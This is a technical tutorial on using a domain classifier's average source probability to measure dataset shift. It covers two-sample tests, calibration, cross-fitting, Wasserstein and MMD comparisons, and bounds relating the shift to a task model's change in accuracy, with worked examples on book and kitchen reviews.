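If G is the probability of "source", PAD has the wrong sign. In the length example, the mean gap between G and I is 0.436 on both sides, so E is 0.564 and PAD is −0.129. A better classifier would make PAD more negative. If G is the probability of "target", the mean gap is 0.564, E is 0.436 and PAD is 0.129. This equals 1 − 2A, the triangular discrimination, and is less than half of the 0.3 that the classical definition gives on the same scale.

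Their plots support the second reading, but only on the sign. For sentiment classification, the PAD axis runs from 0.65 to 1.00. The axis for PAD*, a variant in which the domain classifier receives the task model's last hidden layer instead of the text, runs from 0.5 to 0.9. If these are values of 1 − 2A, the average source probabilities lie between 0 and 0.175 for PAD and between 0.05 and 0.25 for PAD*. The plots don't show whether the experiments averaged probabilities, because values from 0.5 to 0.9 could equally be plain accuracies. If the code follows the formula, Elsahar and Gallé's PAD is closer to the average source probability than to the PAD of Ganin and colleagues.

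### Measuring a shift and testing for one

A domain classifier can also be used to test whether there is any shift at all. This is easy to confuse with measuring the size of the shift, because both start from the same held-out predictions. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a toolbox that sorts shift detectors into distance scores, statistical tests and domain classifiers. With a domain classifier, the toolbox flags a shift when accuracy or AUC is significantly above chance. The significance requirement makes this a test, even though accuracy and AUC also measure the size of the shift.

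The standard classifier two-sample test, from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), uses the domain classifier's accuracy on held-out examples as its statistic. If the two distributions are identical, each held-out prediction has a probability of 1/2 of being correct, and the accuracy over n held-out examples is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). The p-value is the probability, under this normal distribution, of an accuracy at least as high as the observed one.

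Suppose the accuracy is 51%. With 1,000 held-out examples, the p-value is 0.26. With 10,000 it is 0.023, and with 100,000 it is about one in eight billion. The estimated total variation distance is 0.02 each time. At that distance, the ideal average source probability is between 0.49 and 0.4998, close to the 0.5 for no shift. Conversely, a classifier that gets 13 of 20 held-out examples right has a p-value of 0.13, even though its 65% accuracy matches that of the ideal classifier in the length example.

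Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of the test, its chance of detecting a real difference. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 51% and a significance level of 5%, the power is 16% with 1,000 held-out examples, 64% with 10,000 and practically 100% with 100,000. In one of their experiments, a small neural network was used to tell apart papers from different subject areas of a machine-learning conference, with between 138 and 394 papers held out. The power was 1.00 for all five pairs of areas, which is excellent for a test but doesn't show which pair is furthest apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend reporting the accuracy alongside the p-value for this reason.

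*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether two versions of a self-driving car met comparable traffic, also found the same p-value for shifts of different sizes. On synthetic data, the classifier's accuracy was 0.531 for a localised difference and 0.649 for a large one, but the p-value was 0.012 both times. A likely reason is that these were permutation tests, which shuffle the origin labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels do at least as well as the real ones, so the p-value has a minimum set by the number of shuffles. Lu and colleagues base their decisions on the accuracy instead, with an allowance for sampling error. They look for local differences only when the shift is moderate, and stop when it is undetectable or so large that a local analysis would add little.

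Even with more data, a shift can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) considers a real effect that is smaller than the smallest effect anyone cares about. As the sample grows, the probability of finding the effect significant tends to 1, and so does the probability of establishing that it is negligible. It helps to decide beforehand how large a shift must be to matter, and to compare the estimate with that threshold. A stricter significance level doesn't help, because the test still compares the effect with zero.

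Lu and colleagues show that twice a domain classifier's advantage over chance is never more than the total variation distance between source and target. High accuracy therefore proves that the shift is at least a certain size, but low accuracy sets no upper limit on it.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* lists two drawbacks of accuracy as a test statistic. The test cannot use the training examples, which is a problem with small datasets, and it loses power because accuracy takes only discrete values. Statistics computed from the classifier's probabilities avoid the second drawback. One of the tests in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* checks whether the classifier's probability is constant across inputs, which for an ideal classifier is true only when the distributions are the same. The average source probability could also be used in a permutation test if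 the classifier is retrained after each shuffle.

### When the distributions no longer overlap

Once the source and target have no inputs in common, moving them further apart changes none of the numbers above. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with uniform distributions on two parallel vertical line segments in the plane, a distance θ apart. For any nonzero θ, the total variation distance is 1 and JS is ln 2. (The paper's printed definition of JS omits the factors of one half that this value requires.) An ideal classifier separates the segments perfectly at any such distance, so A is 0, PAD is 2 and AUC is 1.

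The Wasserstein distance between the segments is θ. It is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart inputs are as well as how often each occurs. If long, medium and short reviews have 300, 150 and 50 words, turning the book reviews into the kitchen reviews means moving 30% of the probability from long to short, a distance of 250 words. The Wasserstein distance is then 75 words. If the long reviews had 3,000 words instead, it would be 885 words, but every number from the classifier would stay the same.

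Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on distance through a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. Its square is the average similarity within the source plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them. Whether MMD saturates as the source and target move apart depends on the kernel. With a smooth bounded kernel such as exp(−(x − y)²/2), the similarity between far-apart inputs is already practically zero, so moving them further apart barely changes MMD. *Wasserstein gradient flows of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with energy kernels* (Rosenzweig, Slepčev and Wang, 2026) studies kernels based on the negative distance between inputs, which keep falling as the distance grows.

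For two normal distributions with variance 1, each of these quantities has a formula or is easy to compute by numerical integration. The energy column uses the kernel −|x − y|/2.

| Gap between means | 1 − 2A | AUC | MMD, bounded kernel | MMD, energy kernel | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.760 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.921 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.998 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 4 |
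| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.07 | 2.62 | 8 |

When the gap grows from 4 to 8, the classifier's numbers and the bounded MMD hardly change, while the Wasserstein distance doubles. Text domains are often this easy to separate, and Elsahar and Gallé's PAD axis extends to 1.00.

Wasserstein distance and MMD are integral probability metrics, which take the largest difference between the source and target averages of a function, over a restricted class of functions. For Wasserstein distance, the function's value may not change by more than the distance between two inputs. For MMD, the kernel determines which functions qualify. H-divergence also has this form, with yes-or-no classifiers as the functions. The triangular discrimination and JS are φ-divergences and do not have this form. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) prove in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*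 that total variation is the only non-trivial measure in both groups.

Wasserstein distance is sensitive to how far apart the distributions are, but in high dimensions it takes more data to estimate than MMD. According to *Learning Monge maps with constrained drifting models* (2026), the error in estimating MMD from n examples shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions, while the error for Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples for MMD, but about a thousand times as many for Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions.

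Someone also has to choose the distance or the kernel, and for reviews there is no obvious choice. A distance based on word counts puts "the lid won't stay shut" close to "the lid stays shut", and puts two enthusiastic reviews far apart if their vocabularies differ. An ideal domain classifier doesn't need this choice, because its scores stay the same under any reversible re-encoding of the inputs. For the same reason, it can separate the source and target completely when the difference between them is tiny. If a sensor's noise-free readings all rise by a thousandth of a unit and no new reading coincides with an old one, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 and the average source probability is 0.

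## When a trained classifier's average can be read as a distance

The average source probability equals A, the exact measure of overlap, only for an ideal classifier. Some faults in a trained classifier raise its average towards 0.5 and understate the shift, while others lower it towards 0 and exaggerate the shift. Below, s(x) is still the ideal source probability, and ŝ(x) is the trained classifier's estimate of it. Most of the examples again use the book and kitchen reviews that differ only in length, where A is 0.436 and the triangular discrimination, 1 − 2A, is 0.129.

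### Unequal samples

Training on nine book reviews for every kitchen review hides a shift, because the average is 0.9 when there is no shift and falls only to about 0.853 in the length example. With the ratio reversed, identical distributions give an average of 0.1, which would be mistaken for a distance of 0.8.

The remedy is to correct every score before averaging. If the training data has n source and m target examples, Bayes' rule makes the odds of "source" n/m times too large, so

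corrected odds = ŝ/(1 − ŝ) × m/n,

and the corrected score is the corrected odds divided by one plus the corrected odds. In a pool of 9,000 book and 1,000 kitchen reviews, 4,500 long reviews are about books and 200 about kitchens. The raw odds are 22.5, dividing by nine gives 2.5, and the score returns to 5/7. Short reviews go from 3.6 to 0.4, or 2/7, and the average returns to 0.436. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same correction to density ratios, and *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* does it in logarithms, by subtracting log(n/m) from the log-odds.

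The correction also magnifies errors. The raw score for a long review is 0.957, and an error of 0.01 there becomes about 0.05 after the correction. Severe imbalance makes such errors more likely because the larger sample dominates the training objective. *From Imbalance to Evidence* therefore cuts the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one, trains a classifier on each block together with the small sample, and scores the same held-out examples with every classifier. For the nine-to-one reviews, this gives nine balanced classifiers, and one can then take the mean of their average scores. Using all the book reviews this way takes more computing than discarding eight ninths of them.

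### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Suppose we replace the ideal scores with votes: 1 for long reviews, 0 for short ones and 0.5 for medium ones, which are equally common in both domains. The average over the kitchen reviews falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the apparent distance rises from 0.129 to 0.30, although the votes contain no more information than the scores.

If the medium reviews must all be counted on one side, the distance depends on which side. Counting them as source makes the average 0.5, a distance of 0. Counting them as target makes it 0.2, a distance of 0.6. A simple check catches both cases. The mean of ŝ over equal numbers of source and target examples should be 0.5, but it is 0.65 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this condition global balance and point out that it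 is weaker than calibration. For example, the votes with 0.5 for medium reviews pass the check but are badly overconfident.

Global balance does at least limit the damage. When it holds, the mean scores over source and target add up to 1, so the apparent distance equals the gap between them:

gap = ∫ ŝ(x) (p(x) − q(x)) dx.

The gap is linear in the score, so it widens whenever ŝ moves towards 1 where p exceeds q, or towards 0 where q exceeds p. It is largest when ŝ reaches those values everywhere, and it then equals the total variation distance. An overconfident but balanced classifier can therefore inflate the distance only up to the total variation distance, which is 0.30 here. An unbalanced classifier can exceed that limit. For example, one that gives every input a score of 0 has an average of 0 and an apparent distance of 1.

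Medical statisticians found the same problem with the gap between the mean predicted risk of patients who fall ill and that of patients who don't. Integrated discrimination improvement, a popular measure of what a new blood test adds to a risk model, is the change in this gap. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their average score by stating false probabilities, and Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, explains that this measure is not proper. It can therefore show an improvement from a useless test, and often does when the models are poorly calibrated. In the simulations of *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014), even the model that had generated the data could be "improved" without any new measurements.

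The Brier score, the mean squared gap between score and true origin, is proper, and it provides a useful second opinion. Call it B, with equal weight on the two sides. It is A/2 for an ideal classifier, and any other classifier adds its mean squared error in estimating s, so

1 − 4B = (1 − 2A) − 4 × mean of (ŝ − s)².

Apart from sampling error, 1 − 4B on held-out data never exceeds the triangular discrimination, however bad the classifier is. *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences* provides the underlying connection by pairing least-squares loss with triangular discrimination, and logistic loss with a distance built from Kullback–Leibler divergences. The table applies both formulas to the length example.

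| Scores | Average over target | 1 − 2 × average | 1 − 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Log-odds doubled (overconfident) | 0.391 | 0.217 | 0.067 |
| Log-odds halved (underconfident) | 0.466 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Votes, 0.5 for medium | 0.350 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| Long and medium merged, calibrated | 0.451 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Always 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |

The two columns agree when the scores are calibrated. A large gap between them suggests miscalibration, and its sign usually indicates whether the scores are overconfident or underconfident.

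The remedy is recalibration, which means fitting a function from raw scores to observed proportions on data the classifier did not train on. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing function. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log-odds by one constant, which would correct the second and third rows exactly. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a classifier that is biased towards one domain overall. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), temperature scaling alone prepares scores poorly for correcting class proportions, and adding a bias term for each class helps. When the source and target samples differ in size, the simplest approach is to recalibrate at the training proportions and then correct the odds.

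The evidence is mixed on how often domain classifiers need recalibration. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked a large neural network as it learned to sort images into ten classes. Its calibration and its ability to separate the classes were best at different points in training. Stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two, so they recommend training for separation and recalibrating afterwards. The fall in loss from recalibration then estimates how miscalibrated the classifier was. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) used small binary classifiers to tell real data from generated data, and found them well calibrated on held-out examples without any correction. But *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) warns that source-versus-target classifiers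 overfit finite samples and become too confident. A calibration plot takes a few minutes, so there seems to be little reason to skip it.

Some published warnings about classifier-based density ratios are less serious for the average source probability. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical evidence that these ratios can be severely biased when samples are unequal or overlap poorly. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) found large errors in the tails after calibrating scores with smoothed density estimates. Errors in the tails affect the average less than errors near 0.5, because scores are bounded while density ratios have no upper limit. If the true q/p for some input is 100 and the estimate is 1,000, the source probability only moves from 0.0099 to 0.0010.

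### Classifiers that miss differences

Merging long and medium reviews lowers the ideal distance from 0.129 to 0.099. A weak but calibrated classifier that cannot distinguish long from medium reviews understates the shift by the same amount, because it must score both at 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615.

This is true in general, and the proof needs only the fact that the lowest Brier score anyone can achieve from x is A/2. Let T(x) be any function of the input, such as a coarser set of lengths. A rule that predicts the origin from T(x) is also a rule that predicts it from x, since one can compute T first and then apply the rule. The best rule based on T(x) therefore cannot have a lower Brier score than the best rule based on x. If A_T is the ideal average for someone who sees only T(x), it follows that A_T/2 ≥ A/2, and so

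1 − 2A_T ≤ 1 − 2A.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives the argument in this form for any measure of risk, including when T adds random noise. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) cites Csiszár (1972) for the f-divergence version.

To apply this result to a trained classifier, let T(x) be the classifier's score. If the classifier is calibrated, its score for an example is the probability that the example came from the source, given only that score. The average score over target examples is therefore exactly A_T, and 1 − 2A_T is a lower bound on the true distance.

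Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's decomposition of the Brier score implies that merging raises the average by twice the mean squared difference between the ideal and merged scores over the pooled data. Merging moves long reviews from 0.714 to 0.615 and medium ones from 0.5 to 0.615, which raises the average by 0.015, from 0.436 to 0.451. They also give an extreme example in which one input has a 90% chance of a positive label and an equally common one has a 10% chance. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the label were an input's origin, source or target, the true distance would be 0.64, but the distance computed from the classifier's average would be 0.

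Recalibration can't help here, because it assigns new values to existing scores and can't separate inputs that have the same score. Separating them requires a better classifier or more data. It makes sense to try several classifiers and keep the one with the lowest held-out log loss or Brier score. Choosing the one with the lowest average source probability would favour overconfident classifiers.

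Oda, whose method compares the log losses of two classifiers, shows that the choice of classifier can matter a lot. In a test with two informative features among 256, a random forest missed the signal, while gradient boosting detected it from the same 6,000 examples per side. Under-trained classifiers shrank the estimates towards zero in every main experiment. Oda also constructed an exception, which can arise because the method subtracts one loss from another. A single classifier allows no such exception, because ln 2 minus its expected log loss never exceeds the Jensen–Shannon divergence, just as 1 − 4B never exceeds the triangular discrimination. Oda also warns that gradient boosting in the software library scikit-learn automatically turns on early stopping above 10,000 examples. In these tests, early stopping destroyed a subtle signal, so more data could make the estimate worse.

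### Scoring examples the classifier has not seen

A classifier that has memorised its training examples overstates the distance when it scores them again. In the extreme case of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so every target example scores 0 and the average is 0. More regularised classifiers memorise less, but any error from memorising always makes the distance too large.

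Cross-fitting avoids this without giving up data. With 5,000 book reviews and 5,000 kitchen reviews split into five folds, each fold holds 1,000 of each. A classifier trained on four folds scores the fifth, and the process repeats until every fold has been scored. The average then covers all 5,000 kitchen reviews. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) also uses five folds when it estimates a divergence from a classifier's odds.

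Each fold should contain equal numbers of source and target examples. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes the bias that can arise otherwise. With 100 source and 100 target examples, no shift, and one example held out at a time, the source share of the training data is 100/199 (0.5025) when a target example is held out and 99/199 (0.4975) when a source example is. A classifier that has learned only this share gives every target example a higher source probability than every source example. The average source probability over target examples is off from 0.5 by only 0.0025, but the AUC is 0. In the paper's simulations on random data, logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Balanced folds remove the problem, as does dropping one training example from the opposite side each time.

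Near-duplicates can bias the average even when the classifier scores only held-out reviews. Suppose there is no shift, but 30% of the kitchen reviews come in pairs of almost identical texts, and the classifier memorises what it trains on. With five random folds, the other review in a held-out review's pair is in the training data about 80% of the time, so about 24% of the kitchen reviews get a score near 0. If the rest get 0.5, the average is 0.38, which gives an apparent distance of 0.24. If a held-out kitchen review instead has a near-duplicate among the book reviews, the classifier tends to score it as source, which hides part of any shift. Oda also reports leakage from duplicated inputs and concludes that the two datasets must have no inputs in common.

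Related records cause the same problem less obviously when they are split between folds. If one customer wrote 200 of the kitchen reviews, a classifier can learn that customer's habits from 160 of them and recognise the other 40. That is little evidence of whether it can recognise kitchen reviews by anyone else. The remedy is to remove duplicates, then put all records from the same customer, patient, document or conversation in the same fold.

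### Sampling error and a baseline with no shift

For m independent held-out target examples and a fixed classifier, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores)/√m.

In the length example, the scores of the kitchen reviews have a standard deviation of 0.167. With 1,000 reviews, the interval for the average A is 0.425 to 0.446, and the interval for 1 − 2A is 0.108 to 0.149. For the five kitchen reviews scored earlier, which average 0.30, the usual small-sample version of the formula gives a margin of about 0.46, so we can conclude almost nothing from them. If the reviews are grouped by customer, the number of customers matters more than the number of reviews, and resampling whole customers gives a safer interval.

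This interval is for the average of one trained classifier, so it leaves out the variation from training and the gap between that classifier and the ideal one. Cross-fitting has the same limitation. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) derives a normal approximation for a cross-fitted rank statistic. The approximation holds when small changes in the training data barely change the classifier, and it is centred on the value for the classifiers actually trained. Repeating the procedure with new folds and random seeds gives an idea of how much variation training adds.

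A baseline with no shift checks more of the procedure. An analyst can split the book reviews at random into two halves, call one half "target", and rerun everything, including tuning, recalibration and cross-fitting. Over many repeats, for example 99, the averages should centre on 0.5, and their spread shows how much an average can vary by chance alone. Since each half has only 2,500 reviews, the comparison with kitchen reviews should also use 2,500 from each domain.

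Splitting by customer is better than splitting by review because it makes a leak visible in the baseline. If a random split puts reviews by the same customer in both halves, recognising that customer is as likely to mislead the classifier as to help it, so the baseline stays near 0.5 despite the leak. If each customer is entirely in one half but their reviews are spread across folds, the leak lowers the baseline below 0.5.

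A baseline near 0.5 doesn't prove that the classifier is calibrated. When there is no shift, an overconfident classifier is as likely to err towards source as towards target, so its average still centres on 0.5. A second control, in which the shift is known, can help. For example, one can sample one half of the book reviews so that 20% are long, 30% medium and 50% short, leave the other half at the original proportions, and check whether the procedure returns something near 0.436.

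Getting a p-value from the average takes less work than reading it as a distance. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) keeps the trained model fixed and shuffles the origin labels of the held-out scores, which gives a valid test at any sample size. For the average source probability, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with an average at least as low as the real one, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value therefore depends on the number of shuffles. Lu and colleagues used between 60 and 80, and with 80 the minimum is 1/81, or about 0.012.

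An exact p-value computed from a classifier's scores does not show that their average is a distance. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) computes exact p-values from the scores of any classifier, even a biased or overfitted one, and the test's power depends only on how well the scores rank the examples. The doubled log-odds in the table rank reviews exactly as the ideal scores do, so they would give the test the same power, but they overstate the distance by two thirds.

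### What the classifier receives

Every number in this section depends on how the inputs are represented. By the data-processing inequality, replacing the text with features computed from it, such as word counts or a neural embedding, cannot increase the ideal distance. Adding a field to the input can only increase the distance or leave it unchanged. For example, a date stamp would completely separate two datasets from different years, even if nothing else about them differed.

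Trained classifiers don't find everything that a representation contains, so a classifier may find more in an embedding than in the raw text, as Ganin and colleagues found for PAD with autoencoder features. The measured distance can then rise even though the ideal distance has fallen or stayed the same.

The right representation depends on the purpose. Someone checking a data pipeline may want to include date stamps and formatting, because a change in them could reveal a fault. Someone interested in the task model would do better to leave out whatever that model never receives as input, or to use the model's internal features, as Elsahar and Gallé did for PAD*. Either choice is defensible if the report states it.

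### Reporting the number

The following procedure gives readers enough to compare two studies.

1. Describe the representation: which fields the classifier received, how you processed them, and which version of which embedding model you used, if any.
2. Remove duplicates, and give the number of examples and of independent groups on each side.
3. Balance the training data or correct the odds, and say which.
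4. Name the classifier and its settings. Choose them by log loss or Brier score on data that you don't use for the final measurement.
5. Cross-fit with whole groups in each fold, and recalibrate on data that you used neither for training nor for the final scores.
6. Report the average over target examples with its interval, the average over source examples, 1 − 2 × the target average, and 1 − 4B.
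7. Add the averages from the no-shift baseline and the spread over random seeds.

If the source and target averages don't add up to about 1, or if 1 − 4B is well below 1 − 2 × the target average, the scores need more work before they can be read as a distance. Two studies that pass these checks are comparable only if they used the same representation, the same type of classifier and similar amounts of training data. A classifier trained on ten times as much data may pick up differences that one trained on the smaller set would miss, which lowers its average even though the shift is the same size. When the amounts of data differ this much, it is best to rerun the larger study on a random subset the size of the smaller one.

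## What a distance between inputs implies about accuracy

Suppose an average source probability of 0.10 passes all of these checks. The distance 1 − 2A is then at least 0.8, apart from sampling error. Inferring from this distance that the task model has lost a lot of accuracy requires four premises.

1. The target inputs are far from the source inputs, so 1 − 2A is large.
2. Most target inputs are therefore of kinds that are more common in the target than in the source.
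3. The task model makes more errors on those kinds of input than on others.
4. The right label for any given input is still the same.

Unlabelled data can support the first two premises, but not the other two.

### Testing the premises

A calibrated classifier can only understate the distance, so a measured value of 0.8 is good evidence that the source and target inputs differ. But they may differ only in a feature the task model never receives, such as a date stamp.

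The second premise follows by arithmetic. Let B be the set of inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. The share of target inputs in B minus the share of source inputs in B is the total variation distance, which is at least 1 − 2A. If the distance is 0.8, B contains at least 80% of target inputs and at most 20% of source inputs. But if B contains 20% of the source, then 1,000 of 5,000 training reviews are in B, which may be enough for the task model to learn those kinds of input well.

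Whether the model makes more errors in B depends on the model. Let e(x) be its error rate on input x. Under covariate shift this rate is the same in both domains, so the source error is Σ p(x)e(x), the target error is Σ q(x)e(x), and

performance drop = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) e(x).

The table applies this to three task models and the reviews that differ only in length.

| Error on long, medium, short | Source error | Target error | Performance drop |
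|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.190 | 0.075 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.115 | −0.075 |

The average source probability is 0.436 in every row. The shift is from long reviews to short ones, so it lowers the accuracy of a model that is worse on short reviews and raises the accuracy of a model that is worse on long ones by the same amount.

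A little algebra shows how the drop depends on A. Since 1 − 2s = (q − p)/(p + q), the drop is twice the mean of (1 − 2s)e over the pooled data. In the pool, 1 − 2s has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − 2A). It follows that

performance drop = 2 × √(1 − 2A) × σ × ρ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error rates e(x) over the pooled data, and ρ is the correlation between an input's error rate and how target-like it is, measured by 1 − 2s. For the first model in the table, the product is 2 × 0.359 × 0.110 × 0.95, or 0.075. For the last model ρ is −0.95.

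The domain classifier supplies only √(1 − 2A). The other two factors come from the task model, and ρ can take any value from −1 to 1. One reason to expect a positive ρ is that models tend to be worse where they had little training data. But a target can also contain easier inputs. For example, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which accuracy on one set of income data rose by 9.4 points after the shift.

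The same work gives a more general form of the identity that doesn't require covariate shift. Let r be the density of an input together with its label in the target, divided by the same density in the source. The performance drop is the source average of (r − 1) × ℓ, where ℓ is 1 if the task model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The lemma requires that anything that occurs in the target can also occur in the source. In the length example, r is 0.4 for long reviews and 2.5 for short ones, and the formula again gives 0.075 for the first model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the drop depends only on how the shift changes the probability of the model's mistakes, while total variation includes changes everywhere. Two shifts with the same total variation can therefore change accuracy in opposite directions.

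If the labelling rule changes, the error rate at x may be e_P(x) under the source's rule and e_Q(x) under the target's. The drop then has two parts:

performance drop = Σ (q − p) e_P + Σ q (e_Q − e_P).

Suppose a new labelling rule raises the first model's error on short reviews from 0.30 to 0.40. Half of the kitchen reviews are short, so the second part of the drop is 0.05, and the total drop grows from 0.075 to 0.125. The inputs don't change, so the average source probability doesn't either. Label shift can have a similar effect. If more fryers are faulty, an ambiguous review is more likely to be negative than before.

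### The guarantee that does follow

The valid inference runs the other way, from a small distance to a small change in accuracy. Because q − p sums to zero, only differences between error rates matter. Under covariate shift, the change in error is at most the total variation distance times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.25, which is exactly the 0.075 in the table. Without knowing the error rates, one can only say that the gap is at most 1, so

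|performance drop| ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − 2A).

Nguyen and colleagues bound the rise in error by twice the total variation distance, which is looser than necessary. Their bound adds the probability gained by some inputs to the probability lost by others, but only the gains can raise the error. The bound is exact only when there is no shift.

Knowing the source error gives a tighter bound. Call the source error a and the target error b, and reduce each example to whether the model gets it wrong. Discarding the rest can't increase the triangular discrimination, so

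(b − a)² ≤ (1 − 2A)(a + b)(2 − a − b).

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives this inequality for the probability of any event under two distributions and solves it for the larger probability. It uses the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 2(1 − 2A). The product of the last two factors is at most 1, which gives √(1 − 2A) again, but it is much less than 1 when both error rates are low. The table shows the highest target error that the inequality allows.

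| Ideal average A | 1 − 2A | Source error 2% | Source error 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 0.01 | 5.9% | 16.8% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 60.7% | 72.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 91.2% | 99.1% |

For a model with a source error of 2%, the simpler bound would allow a target error of up to 12% in the first row. In the last row, it rules out almost nothing. The guarantee is useful only when the average is very close to 0.5, where a small error in measuring A matters most.

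If the measured distance is too small, the guarantee is invalid. In the earlier example, a calibrated classifier gives a distance of 0 when the true distance is 0.64. One kind of input makes up 90% of the source and 10% of the target. A task model that is always right on that kind and always wrong on the other has an error of 10% on the source and 90% on the target. This change of 0.8 is exactly the square root of the true distance.

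A guarantee of accuracy needs an upper limit on the distance, and a weak but calibrated domain classifier gives only a lower one.

### A bound without covariate shift

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that allows the labelling rule to change. Let H be the class of classifiers that the task model comes from, such as linear classifiers on word counts, and let m be the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

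target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + 4 · √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

- The source error is easy to measure with source labels.
- ½ d_HΔH is the largest difference between the source and target samples in how often two classifiers from H disagree. No labels are needed.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error, and d is again the VC dimension of H. It is even looser than the margin for the H-divergence: about 9.7 for the same word features and sample sizes, although an error rate can't exceed 1.
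- λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares the task model h with h*, the classifier that achieves the joint error. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these steps bound the target error of h by its source error plus ½ d_HΔH plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h*. Replacing the true distributions with samples adds the sampling term.

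The proof uses the events on which two task classifiers in H disagree, so the domain classifier in the bound has to come from the class that can pick out all such events. This is the symmetric-difference class, HΔH, which is usually richer than H.

For example, suppose H contains only cut-offs on length, so each rule labels reviews above some length positive and the rest negative, or the reverse. The source has 40% long, 20% medium and 40% short reviews, and the target has 10%, 80% and 10%. Long and medium reviews are in truth positive, but the task model labels only long ones positive. It is wrong on exactly the medium reviews, so its error rises from 20% on the source to 80% on the target. The correct rule is in H, so λ is 0.

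A domain classifier that also uses one cut-off can separate either the long reviews or the short ones from the rest. Either split gives a difference of 0.3, which would suggest a target error of at most 50%. But the correct rule and the task model disagree on medium reviews, and a classifier needs two cut-offs to isolate those. The difference for medium reviews is 0.6, which raises the bound to 80%, the actual target error.

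An ideal domain classifier avoids this problem because total variation distance covers every event. For the true distributions, one can replace ½ d_HΔH with √(1 − 2A) and omit the sampling term. The bound is not guaranteed to hold with a trained classifier. The theorem requires an upper bound on the distance, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues noted that their trained linear classifier underestimates the distance for linear classifiers, which is no larger than the distance for the symmetric-difference class. They did not present their values as estimates of the error, and for two of their source domains, books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½.

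The joint error, λ, is a more basic difficulty because measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews because one sentiment classifier probably works for all of them. That judgement is about the task, and it could be wrong for another task with the same distance between source and target inputs.

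λ can be large even when every other term is tiny. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place source and target inputs alternately along a line. Every source input has the label 0, and every target input has the label 1. The task model is a threshold rule that outputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and because the points alternate, an interval contains almost equal shares of the source and the target. With 1,000 points on each side, the shares differ by at most 0.001. But a rule that is right on every source input is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target inputs.

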